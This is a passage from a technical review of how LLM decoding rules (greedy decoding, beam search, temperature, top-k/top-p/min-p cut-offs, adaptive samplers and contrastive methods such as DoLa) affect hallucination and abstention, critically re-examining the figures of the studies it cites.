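Once greedy decoding has chosen an opening, all later text depends on it. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) showed that this can produce false statements that the same model identifies as false when asked about them separately. They gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 yes/no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. With greedy decoding, the first token was "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. The models cannot reliably test whether a number is prime in a single step, so this first token was often wrong, and the models then wrote an explanation to support it. GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745. When asked separately, it answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

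Overall, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims in a new conversation, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. All the claims tested were false, so a model inclined to answer "no" would also score well. Asking the models to reason before answering removed all errors on the senator questions and most errors on the prime number questions, which supports the view that committing to an answer early caused many of the errors. Zhang and colleagues suggested that beam search might help by keeping an opening that had not yet committed to an answer among its candidates, but they could not test this through OpenAI's interface.

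Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, later looked for the point at which right and wrong answers diverge. Akarlar sampled 20 completions for each of 61 prompts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which produced both correct and false completions for 27 of them. In 23 of the 25 prompts analyzed, the correct and false completions diverged at the first generated token. Akarlar then copied internal activations from one run into another. At the most effective layer, copying from a false run into a correct one made it go wrong in 87.5% of trials, while copying from a correct run into a false one corrected it in only 33.3%.

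Akarlar concludes that false answers are easy to enter and hard to leave. But fresh runs of the same prompts were correct only 10.4% of the time, so a disturbed run might end up wrong just because most runs did. Each figure also comes from 24 trials at the best of 28 layers. The rescue rate averaged 16% across all layers, not far above 10.4%.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured how much one unsupported claim in a longer text raises the chance that the next is unsupported too. The chance rose by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest Qwen3 model tested and 1.71 in one with 8 billion parameters. The bigger models still made fewer errors overall, although Chakrabarti describes them as less reliable. After a supported claim, the chance of an unsupported one was 74% in the smallest model and 29% in the larger one. Multiplying by the two factors gives chances of roughly 80% and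 50% after an unsupported claim.

Token entropy rose at the first unsupported claim but fell by half within one token. Entropy over meanings was about 30% lower on the unsupported claims that directly followed than on the first one. A decoding rule that uses uncertainty to detect errors is therefore most likely to work at the start of an error.

### When greedy decoding is the most accurate choice

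Greedy decoding can still be the best rule when a question has one short answer. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering*, prove this under certain conditions. Let $q(a)$ be the probability the model gives to answer $a$, and $p(a)$ the actual probability that it is correct. Let $a^1$ be the model's top answer, and let $\alpha$ stand for a rule that samples answers at random. The first condition is

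$$\mathbb{E}\left[q(a^1) - q(a)\right] \;\ge\; \text{ECE}^1 + \text{ECE}^{\alpha}$$

where the average is over questions and over the answers $a$ that the sampling rule draws. The two terms on the right are the average gaps between $q$ and $p$ for greedy and for sampled answers.

Greedy decoding's accuracy is at least the average confidence in the top answers minus their calibration gap, and the sampler's accuracy is at most the average confidence in the sampled answers plus their gap. Suppose the top answers have an average confidence of 0.88 and a gap of 0.02, and the sampled answers have 0.80 and 0.03. Greedy decoding is then right at least 86% of the time and the sampler at most 83%. If greedy decoding's lower bound is not above the sampler's upper bound, either method may be more accurate.

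Chen and colleagues add a second sufficient condition, intended for models whose lower-ranked answers are badly calibrated. It can be rearranged as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[p(a) + \frac{1-p(a)^2}{2q(a)}\right] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\left[q(a^1)\right] - \text{ECE}^1$$

This condition is almost useless because it can hold only if greedy decoding is already right every time. Any answer below the top one has $q(a) \le 1/2$, so its term on the left is at least 1. The top answer's term is at least $p(a^1)$, and the right side cannot exceed greedy accuracy.

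In practice, the first condition held on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, for top-$k$ sampling (sampling from the $k$ most probable tokens) in all three models tested. With Qwen2.5-VL 3B, greedy decoding answered 83.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 81.1% for the best sampling setting and 81.4% for the best beam search. Across three models and three benchmarks, greedy decoding beat the best sampling method by more than one standard deviation in 24 of 27 comparisons, even though the setup favored sampling because the experimenters chose the samplers' settings on the same questions they reported. Greedy decoding clearly lost only once, with LLaVA-1.5, whose top answers were less well calibrated. A developer can estimate in advance whether the condition holds, and 200 labeled training questions were enough to predict the ChartQA result.

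The theorem is about accuracy, which scores an abstention the same as a wrong answer. In the birthday example, greedy decoding is right 0.27% of the time, random sampling is right 0.19% of the time, and exact search is never right. Greedy decoding is the most accurate of the three but also gives the most wrong answers.

Greedy decoding's advantage over beam search does not always extend to the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Qwen3-VL-Thinking 4B, which reasons before answering, scored 54.1% with greedy decoding throughout on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images. It scored 59.8% with beam search throughout, and 60.9% with beam search for the reasoning and greedy decoding for the answer.

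### Beam search on summaries and captions

Beam search suits tasks whose output length is fairly predictable, such as summarization. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, compared it with greedy decoding and random sampling on two sets of news articles, using the BART model. Human raters checked 200 summaries per method and data set against the source article. The table gives the share without any factual error:

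| Decoding rule | CNN/DM | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, width 10 | 98.0% | 43.5% |
| Greedy | 92.5% | 45.0% |
| Random sampling from the top 90% of probability | 81.5% | 32.0% |

Sampling did worst on both sets. Beam search clearly beat greedy decoding on CNN/DM, but on XSum the difference amounts to three summaries and could easily be due to chance. Training data may explain the contrast. Wan and colleagues cite earlier work that found unsupported content in more than 70% of reference summaries, a problem associated mainly with XSum. A model trained on such summaries gives unsupported details a high probability, so a more thorough search for probable text will not remove them. When Wan and colleagues made beam search favor tokens that led to summaries closer to the source, the share of XSum summaries without errors rose to 56.5%.

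A wider search did not help in image captioning either. *CLOSE* (2026) reports that 50.0% of LLaVA-1.5's captions mentioned an object missing from the picture with greedy decoding, compared with 53.8% with beam search at a width of 5.

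## Random sampling: temperature, cut-offs and rules that tighten when the model is unsure

Random sampling draws each token in proportion to its probability, so the same model can answer a question on one run and output "I don't know" on the next. Developers usually adjust the draw with a temperature, which makes the distribution more or less concentrated, and a cut-off, which removes improbable tokens before the draw. Both change how often the model guesses, without giving it any new knowledge.

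### What temperature does

The system divides every logit by the temperature $T$ before it applies the softmax formula:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged. For the question about the capital of France, with the same made-up logits as before, other temperatures give these probabilities:

| Candidate first token | $T = 0.5$ | $T = 1$ | $T = 2$ |
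|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.787 | 0.574 | 0.436 |
| The | 0.107 | 0.211 | 0.264 |
| It | 0.107 | 0.211 | 0.264 |
| Madrid | below 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.036 |

*Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) explains that the top token's probability approaches 1 as $T$ approaches 0, and that all tokens become equally probable as $T$ grows without limit. A temperature of exactly 0 would mean dividing by zero, so in practice it stands for greedy decoding. According to the same paper, OpenAI's interface and vLLM, a widely used program for running models, typically report probabilities computed at a temperature of 1, whatever temperature they used to pick the token. An uncertainty score based on those probabilities can therefore describe a different distribution from the one that produced the text.

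Dividing the logits by $T$ has the same effect as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling. In the birthday example, the model first chooses between starting an answer, which can only be a guess, and starting "I don't know". If answering has probability $a$ at a temperature of 1, the guess rate at temperature $T$ is

$$\frac{a^{1/T}}{a^{1/T} + (1-a)^{1/T}}$$

With $a = 0.7$ and $T = 0.5$, this is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or 84%. The table compares this model with one that leans the other way:

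| Guess rate at $T = 1$ | $T = 0$ | $T = 0.5$ | $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100% | 84% | 60% |
| 40% | 0% | 31% | 45% |

A low temperature strengthens whichever tendency is already stronger, and a high one moves both models toward an even split. Setting the temperature to 0, as is commonly advised for factual questions, would make the first model guess every time and stop the second from guessing. Tests by Nguyen and colleagues showed that real models have both tendencies, so a lower temperature would tend to increase guessing on some questions and reduce it on others.

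Temperature changes the probabilities of individual tokens, so it can also reverse whether the model is more likely to answer or abstain. In the earlier example, greedy decoding starts with "She" although three abstaining tokens have a combined probability of 60%. The model usually abstains at a temperature of 1, but at 0.5 it is about equally likely to answer or abstain.

If a model has started a sentence with "She was born on" and assigns equal probability to all 365 dates, temperature doesn't affect its accuracy, because the probabilities stay equal at any temperature. Temperature does matter when the model has partial knowledge. If the right date has a probability of 60% and one wrong date has 40%, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the chance of a correct answer to 69%, and a temperature of 0 makes it 100%. If the wrong date has the 60%, lowering the temperature makes the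 model wrong more often.

### Cut-offs

Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose total probability reaches $p$. Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction $m$ of the top token's. With the candidates $v_1, v_2, \dots$ in order of probability, the three rules keep these sets:

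$$A_{\text{top-}k} = \{v_1, \dots, v_k\}$$

$$A_{\text{top-}p} = \{v_1, \dots, v_J\}, \qquad J = \min\Big\{\, j : \sum_{i=1}^{j} P(v_i) \ge p \,\Big\}$$

$$A_{\text{min-}p} = \{\, v : P(v) \ge m \, P(v_1) \,\}$$

The system then divides the remaining probabilities by their total, so that they add up to 1 again, and draws from them.

Cut-offs remove unlikely tokens whether they begin a wrong answer or an abstention. In the question about the capital of France, a top-k of 3, a top-p of 0.9 and a min-p of 0.1 all keep "Paris", "The" and "It" and remove "Madrid", the only wrong answer. In the birthday question, which has the same four probabilities, the 0.4% token is "I", the start of "I don't know". The same cut-offs remove it, leaving the model no way to abstain.

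When the model gives answering a probability of 70% and abstaining 30%, a top-p of 0.9 keeps both options, while a top-p of 0.7 or lower keeps only the answer. If the model answers, the 365 possible dates are equally probable, so a min-p of 0.1 keeps all of them, while a top-k of 50 keeps 50 and a top-p of 0.9 keeps 329. The chance of naming the right date is still 1 in 365 with each of these three cut-offs.

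Min-p therefore allows the most variety where the distribution is flattest. *Sample Smart, Not Hard* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2025) notes that it appears to help creative writing, although a later critique disputed its benefits. On factual questions, a flat distribution can mean that the model lacks the answer, and then variety only produces more wrong answers.

Cut-offs matter most at high temperatures, which give the thousands of improbable tokens a large combined probability. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that Olmo-3-7B-Instruct never produced a properly marked final answer at a temperature of 2 when it sampled from the whole vocabulary. The experimenters had to restrict sampling to the 20 most probable tokens to measure how often the model abstained.

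### A large test with documents

The largest test of temperature is *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* by JV Roig of Kamiwaza AI (2026). Roig ran 35 open-weight models on questions about supplied documents, processing 172 billion tokens. The temperatures were 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, with eight runs per configuration, and the documents filled about 32,000, 128,000 or 200,000 tokens.

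Roig created a database of fictional facts and used templates to turn it into documents, so a program could check every answer without a human or AI judge. Some questions asked about entities that appeared nowhere in the documents, or about details that a particular document left out. The fabrication rate is the share of these questions that a model got wrong, usually by giving a specific answer instead of reporting that the information was missing. Other questions had answers in the documents, to catch models that simply refuse. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B found facts in a single document almost equally well (91% and 90%), but their lowest fabrication rates were 3.4% and 49.5%.

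Temperature 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 54 of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. Roig concludes that higher temperatures reduce fabrication in the majority of models, because the lowest fabrication rate came at a temperature above 0 in 48 of the 90 combinations (53%). But this compares one temperature with the best of three. If the four rates differed only by chance, one of the three higher temperatures would have the lowest rate 75% of the time. Temperature 0 had the lowest rate in 42 combinations, compared with the 22 or 23 expected by chance.

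This does not show that temperature 0 generally reduces fabrication either. The 75% figure assumes that each temperature is equally likely to have the lowest fabrication rate. But if a model's rate rises or falls steadily with temperature, the lowest rate is always at 0 or 1.0. If the rate rises for half the models and falls for the other half, temperature 0 would have the lowest rate half the time, close to the 47% that Roig observed. The count therefore fits the birthday example, where a lower temperature makes some models guess more and others less. However, the 90 combinations are not independent, since many involve the same model on different hardware or with longer documents.

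The effect was also small. In Roig's results for the shortest documents, switching from the settings that gave a model its best accuracy to those that gave its least fabrication lowered its fabrication rate by a median of 0.2 percentage points, and by 3.5 points at most. Across models, the lowest rates ranged from 1.2% to 78%. Longer documents made a large difference for some models. GLM 4.6's lowest rate rose from 7% with 32,000 tokens to 70% with 200,000.

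In Roig's separate figures for DeepSeek V3.1, the fabrication rate on Nvidia hardware rose with temperature, from 6.35% to 8.43%. On AMD hardware, it was exactly 14.38% at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.7. Roig suspects that an older version of vLLM was the cause. If so, the software version affected the rate more than the temperature did.

Raising the temperature most clearly reduced endless repetition. With long documents, some models at temperature 0 repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. Llama 3.1 8B did this on 14.05% of questions with 128,000 tokens, and on 2.05% at temperature 1.0. For GLM 4.7 with 200,000 tokens, the share fell from 2.59% to 0.05%. Greedy decoding cannot leave a loop once repetition is the most probable continuation, whereas random sampling occasionally picks something else. If Roig's scoring counts an endless answer to a question about a missing entity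 as fabrication, some of the apparent benefit of higher temperatures comes from fewer loops rather than fewer invented facts.

### Where higher temperatures increase invention

Stopping a model from repeating itself does not help much if it has nothing true to add. Ivgi and colleagues compiled 95 questions with real answers, such as the colors of the Olympic rings, and prompted for 25 items each time, although no question had more than 15 correct ones. With greedy decoding, Pythia-12B almost always listed correct items first, then invented some, and finally repeated earlier ones.

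Ivgi and colleagues then drew five completions per question at a series of increasing temperatures. Repetition decreased, but the number of invented items rose and the number of correct ones fell. They found the same trend in other models and with top-p sampling. They explain that correct items are lost because random sampling misses a correct token with a probability of 0.51 almost half the time, while greedy decoding always selects it. Invented items are harder for a reader to notice than repetition because they look like the other items in the list.

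When Ivgi and colleagues prompted instruction-tuned models to list only facts they were sure of and then stop, nearly all the models invented more items than they had without that instruction.

The two studies tested different choices. Roig's questions about missing entities allowed a model to report that the information was absent, so a random draw could turn a guess into a correct abstention. A 25-item numbered list already makes abstention improbable, and random draws mostly replace correct or repeated items with invented ones. The models in the list study were also older, and many were not trained to follow instructions.

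A similar pattern appears in text continuation, where a model also has little reason to abstain. *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (Lee, Ping and colleagues, 2022) compared greedy decoding with top-p sampling at 0.9 in five models with 126 million to 530 billion parameters. It measured the share of names in the generated text that did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. This share was higher with top-p sampling in every model, rising from 20.9% to 33.3% in the largest.

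Raising the temperature may do no harm while it stays low. In *HalluDial*, Luo, Shen and colleagues (2024) had models reply in conversations using supplied background text, and used a fine-tuned judge model to check the replies. The hallucination rate stayed fairly stable at low temperatures and then rose sharply. Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, found a similar threshold on multiple-choice questions. GPT-3.5's accuracy on 1,000 questions did not change significantly between temperatures of 0 and 1. On a smaller set of 100 questions, accuracy began to fall above 1 and reached zero at about 1.6, where the text was incoherent.

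The average in that test stayed stable, but results on individual questions changed with temperature. At temperature 0, the model tended to get a question right on all ten attempts or on none. At higher temperatures, it was right on some attempts and wrong on others, but the gains and losses nearly canceled out.

Newer tests also found that temperature had little effect in the ordinary range. *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations about legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and coding, reports that temperature had a negligible effect on hallucination. In *Grounded Optimization* (2026), which tested how models rewrite personal documents, GPT-4.1-nano averaged 2.48 detected errors at temperature 0 and 1.80 at 1.0. The totals imply only 25 documents per temperature, and the standard deviation exceeded the average at every setting, so the difference could easily be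 due to chance. The detector also classed almost none of the errors as fabrication.

These results suggest that changing the temperature between 0 and 1 has little effect on how often, on average, a model makes things up when it can abstain. When the prompt or task doesn't let it abstain, more randomness tends to add errors.

### Tightening the cut-off within a sentence

A fixed temperature or cut-off applies the same setting to every token. Random sampling can make an answer wrong when the model is choosing between two dates, but it is harmless when the choice is between "The" and "It". Several methods therefore vary the amount of randomness during generation.

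Factual-nucleus sampling, which Lee and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses a token's position in the sentence. They reasoned that almost any opening can lead to a true sentence, but that each further word leaves fewer true ways to continue. In their example, "Samuel Witwer's father is" contains no error, and the false claim comes only with "a Lutheran minister". Their rule sets the top-p value for the $t$-th token of a sentence to

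$$p_t = \max\{\omega,\; p\,\lambda^{t-1}\}$$

where $p$ is the starting value, $\lambda$ is the factor by which it shrinks at each token, and $\omega$ is a lower limit. With $p = 0.9$, $\lambda = 0.9$ and $\omega = 0.3$, the value is 0.9 for the first token, 0.59 for the fifth and 0.35 for the tenth, and it stays at 0.3 from the twelfth onward. After a full stop it returns to 0.9.

Lee and colleagues tested these settings by having a 1.3-billion-parameter model continue factual sentences. Diversity in the table is the share of four-word sequences that are distinct across ten continuations of the same prompt.

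| Decoding rule | Names not in the article | Continuations that Wikipedia supports | Diversity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 39.9% | 12.9% | 0.05 | 33.1% |
| Top-p 0.9 | 52.4% | 2.9% | 0.88 | 0.2% |
| Factual-nucleus | 42.1% | 10.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |

The rule removes most of the additional errors that top-p sampling causes, but it is still slightly less accurate than greedy decoding. It produces more varied and less repetitive text than greedy decoding, although the diversity comparison exaggerates the difference in variety, because greedy decoding writes the same continuation ten times and so cannot score above 0.1. Lowering a fixed top-p value would also reduce errors, so Lee and colleagues compared the rule with fixed values down to 0.3. The rule made fewer errors at equal diversity.

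Position in the sentence is only a rough sign of risk. A sentence that opens with a name or date can go wrong at its first token, where the rule allows the most randomness. The rule also doesn't measure whether the model is unsure, so at the end of a sentence it restricts sampling as much for a well-known fact as for an unknown one.

### Predicting how unsure a model should be

High entropy can come from missing knowledge or from having many suitable words to choose from, and token probabilities alone cannot distinguish the two. *REAL Sampling* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate them, starting from the observation that larger models in a family, trained on the same text, tend to have lower entropy. If a small model is unsure who wrote a film and a larger one is less unsure, the uncertainty comes from the small model's lack of knowledge. If models of all sizes are equally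 unsure how to begin a sentence, there are probably many good ways to begin it.

The method has four steps:

1. Before deployment, run seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on text from Wikipedia and the web, and record the entropy of each model at each token.
2. Train a copy of the smallest model to predict, from the preceding text alone, how entropy falls as model size increases.
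3. During generation, use this predictor to estimate the entropy of the model in use and the entropy of an imaginary, infinitely large model. The difference is the residual entropy.
4. Set the top-p value for the next token according to the residual entropy, with a lower value when the residual is larger.

The predicted curve for a context $c$ is

$$e_c(s) = z_c + b_c\left(\frac{a_{c,0.5}}{x_c(s)^{0.5}} + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{a_{c,k}}{x_c(s)^k}\right), \qquad x_c(s) = \max\big(1,\; q_c(s - g_c)\big)$$

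where $s$ is the logarithm of the model's size and $K$ is 10 in the main experiments. The predictor supplies all the other quantities. None of them can be negative, so the predicted entropy never rises with size. As $s$ grows, the terms in the large brackets shrink to zero and only $z_c$ remains, which is the estimated entropy of the infinitely large model. For a model of size $s_N$, the top-p value is then

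$$p_c = \exp\left(-\frac{e_c(s_N) - z_c}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\tau$ is a setting that controls how strict the rule is, separate from the sampling temperature.

Suppose a film had two screenwriters, and the model gives each of them 30% and each of eight wrong names 5%. Its entropy (with natural logarithms) is about 1.92. An ideal model that gave each true name 50% would have an entropy of 0.69, so the residual is 1.23. The top-p value is 0.29 with $\tau = 1$ and 0.54 with $\tau = 2$. Both are below the 60% that the true names have together, so wrong names are excluded. With $\tau = 3$ the value rises to 0.66, and a wrong name can be sampled.

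Chang and colleagues prove that with $\tau = 1$ the rule excludes every false token, provided that the true tokens rank above the false ones in the right proportions and the estimate of the residual is exact. Their human evaluation used $\tau = 2$, for which the theorem gives a looser limit. For example, if the true tokens have a total probability of 60%, the theorem guarantees only that the top-p value is at most 0.77, which could let false tokens through.

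The condition that true tokens rank first also excludes the hardest cases, such as a birthday that appears nowhere in the training text. The model has no basis for ranking the right date above the others. A larger model could not have learned the date either, so its entropy would be as high as a small model's. The residual would then be near zero, and the rule would allow every date. The small predictor may partly compensate because it learns general patterns, such as that names usually become more predictable as models grow, but it cannot learn which particular facts are missing.

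REAL sampling made fewer errors at equal diversity than top-p and every other cut-off rule in the comparison. The test was the same kind that Lee and colleagues used, with Pythia 6.9B as the main model. REAL sampling also worked with two models from other families, using the predictor trained on Pythia. Generation took about 11% longer.

When Chang and colleagues left out the predictor and set the top-p value directly from the model's own entropy, results were much worse, since that rule also restricts harmless choices of wording. Their comparison gives factual-nucleus sampling less support than Lee and colleagues' own results do, because it beat ordinary top-p only when both methods produced fairly uniform text.

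Human raters saw a smaller benefit. They compared continuations of 100 prompts, with settings chosen to give similar diversity. On factual accuracy, they preferred REAL sampling in 26% of comparisons and top-p in 20.5%, and the rest were ties. This difference is not significant. When REAL sampling was combined with contrastive decoding, which subtracts a weaker model's prediction, the preference was significant, at 35.5% against 21.5%. Chang and colleagues report that this combination is more factual than greedy decoding, but they do not report this for REAL sampling alone.

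### Taking the top token when confidence is low

Greedy-Threshold, from Li and colleagues, needs no second model. If the most probable token has a probability below 0.3, the rule takes that token, and otherwise it samples as usual:

$$A = \begin{cases} \{v_1\} & \text{if } P(v_1) < 0.3 \\ \text{all tokens} & \text{if } P(v_1) \ge 0.3 \end{cases}$$

This is the opposite of methods that allow more variety when a model is unsure. Li and colleagues justify it with measurements on mathematics and reasoning problems. They grouped the steps by the probability of the top token and measured how often the token at each rank was correct. At the least confident steps, accuracy was poor in models of every size. Allowing random choices only at those steps did not make the majority answer across many solutions more accurate. Random choices helped most when the top token had a probability between 0.3 and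 0.6.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they took the majority answer from 32 samples. Adding Greedy-Threshold to ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1 changed accuracy as follows:

| Model | Sampling | With Greedy-Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 38.6% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 73.1% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 81.1% | 81.0% |

The largest of these models, which is rarely so unsure, does not benefit. On AIME competition problems, however, the larger GPT-OSS-20B gained more. Its share of correct solutions rose from 48.7% to 55.2% on the 2024 problems and from 56.1% to 59.9% on the 2025 problems. Majority answers from 32 samples hardly changed.

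Simpler rules can do better than Greedy-Threshold. With the smallest Qwen model on GSM8K, min-p scored 46.6% and removing every token with a probability below 0.05 scored 46.7%, compared with 40.6% for Greedy-Threshold. One reason is that Greedy-Threshold samples from the whole vocabulary whenever the top token has a probability of at least 0.3, so it can pick a very improbable token even when the model is confident. The main comparisons also don't include greedy decoding at every step as a baseline, so they cannot show whether keeping any randomness improves a single answer.

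Li and colleagues' best results came from rules that use measured accuracy rather than probability alone. They used problems with known solutions to fit $A$ and $B$ in the curve $10^A P^B$, which estimates a token's chance of being correct from its probability $P$. One of these rules keeps tokens with an estimated chance of at least 5%. It reached 47.1% on the same test, barely ahead of the fixed limit of 0.05.

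All these experiments used reasoning problems, so they provide no direct evidence about what happens when the model lacks a fact. In the birthday example, Greedy-Threshold would not prevent a guess. The top option at the first choice has a probability of 70%, so the rule samples, and the model still answers 70% of the time. Every candidate date has a probability far below 0.3, so the rule takes the most likely one, and the model gives the same unsupported date whenever it answers. This can make the guess harder to detect by comparing several answers, because the dates would agree.

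### Whether users can still set the temperature

Developers who use a company's hosted model may not be able to make any of these changes. *HalluHard*, a benchmark published in February 2026, reports that users could not set the temperature of the OpenAI GPT models it tested. Google let users set the temperature of Gemini 3 but strongly recommended the default of 1.0, warning that lower values could cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning. The experimenters set the temperature to 0 for most of the other models.

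A service can also accept the temperature setting without applying it. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* compared answers at temperatures of 0 and 2 and found that the distribution of answers changed for only two of its models, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. The other models were therefore left out of the temperature test. Developers can run the same check before they rely on a temperature setting. REAL sampling and Greedy-Threshold need even more access because they change the decoding rule at every token. In practice, this usually means running an open-weight model.

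## Contrasting a model with its earlier layers or a weaker model

Contrastive decoding compares two predictions of the next token and favors tokens that the better prediction rates much higher than the worse one. The better prediction comes from the full model. The worse one, called the reference prediction, may come from a smaller model, an early layer of the same model, or a copy that researchers have deliberately made less accurate. Xiang Lisa Li and colleagues introduced the method in 2022 to make text more fluent and coherent, and other researchers then applied it to factual errors. (A related method compares one model's predictions with and without a source document.)

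### The score and the plausibility constraint

If $p(w)$ is the full model's probability for token $w$ and $r(w)$ is the reference's, the contrastive score is

$$s(w) = \log p(w) - \lambda \log r(w)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the contrast. With $\lambda = 0$, the score gives the same ranking as ordinary decoding. With $\lambda = 1$, it is the logarithm of the ratio $p/r$. Suppose the final layer of a model supplies $p$, an early layer supplies $r$, and three of the candidates are these:

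| Token | Final layer | Early layer | Ratio | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.3 | 0.29 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.05 | 7 | 1.95 |
| C | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 100 | 4.61 |

Greedy decoding picks A, but the log-ratio alone picks C, which has almost no probability under the full model. Ratios between tiny probabilities are unreliable, so contrastive methods add a plausibility constraint. This constraint is the min-p rule applied to the full model, which keeps only tokens with $p(w) \ge \alpha \max_v p(v)$. With the usual $\alpha$ of 0.1, a token needs a probability of at least 0.04 here. C is below that threshold, so B now has the highest score. If only A and B pass, a softmax over their scores gives B a probability of 84%.

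The constraint also means that contrast can change the output only where the model is somewhat unsure, which includes both guesses and harmless choices of wording. If the top token has more than 91% of the probability, no other token can reach a tenth of that, so the output is the same as with greedy decoding.

### DoLa: an early layer as the reference

The best-known method of this kind is DoLa, short for Decoding by Contrasting Layers, which Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, designed to need no second model. A transformer processes text through a stack of layers and normally converts only the last layer's result into token probabilities. DoLa also converts intermediate results, using the same output step. It works as follows for each token:

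1. Compute the final distribution $q_N$ and an early distribution $q_j$ for every candidate layer $j$.
2. Choose as the reference the layer $M$ whose distribution differs most from the final one.
3. Remove tokens that fail the plausibility constraint, with $\alpha = 0.1$.
4. Score the rest by $\log q_N - \log q_M$ and apply the softmax formula.

The measure of difference in the second step is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

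$$\text{JSD}(q_N, q_j) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_w q_N(w)\log\frac{q_N(w)}{m(w)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_w q_j(w)\log\frac{q_j(w)}{m(w)}, \qquad m = \frac{q_N + q_j}{2}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. For a 32-layer model, the candidates are the even-numbered layers in either the lower or the upper half, and DoLa uses validation questions to choose the half. DoLa also applies a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. The extra computation made generation 1% to 8% slower.

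Chuang and colleagues illustrate the idea with the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" has a high probability throughout the layers, while the probability of "Olympia", the right answer, rises in the later layers. Subtracting an early layer's predictions therefore favors "Olympia". They also measured where predictions change, using about 3,250 examples with labeled names. In LLaMA-7B, the earlier layer most unlike the final one was layer 20 or higher for 59% of name tokens, compared with 22% of other tokens. This supports the view that predictions of names form late, but it doesn't show that the late changes make those predictions more accurate.

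### What later methods change

DoLa replaces the original scores with the log-ratio, whereas *SLED* (2024) adjusts the final logits. It compares them with the early layers' logits to estimate information that the model contains but its output does not fully reflect, then moves the final logits toward that estimate by an approximate gradient step. Google Research's *Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers* emphasizes that SLED uses every layer rather than one. According to *Decoding Uncertainty* (2025), SLED's two main settings are the number of top tokens to adjust and the step size. A standard gradient step of this kind changes each logit by the step size times the difference between the estimated and current probabilities. In the example above, if the estimate gave A a probability of 0.20 and B 0.70, a step size of 1 would lower A's logit by 0.20 and raise B's by 0.35, enough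 to put B first.

Induce-then-contrast decoding (ICD) instead creates a reference that makes more errors. Its developers fine-tune a copy of the model on false answers and subtract that copy's predictions. Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *DHI*, object that a copy trained on particular false answers learns only a narrow range of errors. Their successor method trains the copy on correct answers but changes the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. If $N$ is the set of positions where the factual answer stands, their formula simplifies to

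$$L = -\sum_{t \notin N} \log P(y_t) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{t \in N} \log P(y_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the plausibility constraint. This formula gives the answer tokens less weight but never penalizes the model for producing them. Guo and colleagues, however, describe a negative loss that pushes the copy away from correct answers more strongly as $\alpha$ rises. That description would fit if a term printed as $1-\alpha$ in the original formula should be $1+\alpha$. They also list $\alpha = 0$ as the setting for TruthfulQA, although their best reported result there used 0.05. DHI also changes training so that later tokens cannot draw on the answer tokens, which means the induced errors disturb the rest of the sentence less.

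*PruneCD* (Yu, Lee et al., 2025) builds the reference by skipping some of the model's middle layers and running all the others. It skips the few layers that, when removed one at a time, lower the model's TruthfulQA multiple-choice score most, such as layers 6, 7, 9 and 12 of Llama 3.1 8B. The full and reduced versions run side by side, and generation was about 6% slower than greedy decoding.

*Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026) keeps DoLa's subtraction and changes only how the layer is chosen. The choice depends on each layer's attention, the weights it gives to earlier tokens when it processes the current one. The paper tests three options: the layer whose attention differs most from the final layer's, the layer with the most widely spread attention, and the layer with the most concentrated attention.

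### Early predictions can be almost flat

Yu and colleagues designed PruneCD after finding that DoLa's reference often carries little information. On 1,000 TriviaQA prompts, the early-layer predictions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had an average entropy of 11.75, using natural logarithms, compared with 1.37 for the full model. The early-layer figure is equivalent to about 127,000 equally probable tokens, in a vocabulary of about 128,000. On average, only 0.43 of the full model's 25 most probable tokens were also in the early layer's top 25. PruneCD's reduced model had an average entropy of 2.27 and shared an average of 15.5 of its top 25 tokens with the full model.

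If the earlier layer or weaker model gives every token the same probability, contrasting with it subtracts the same amount from every token's score and leaves the ranking unchanged. If the probabilities are nearly equal, the subtraction can reorder only tokens whose scores were already close. This fits DoLa's negligible effect on TriviaQA, where it raised the share of exact matches from 67.0% to 67.3%.

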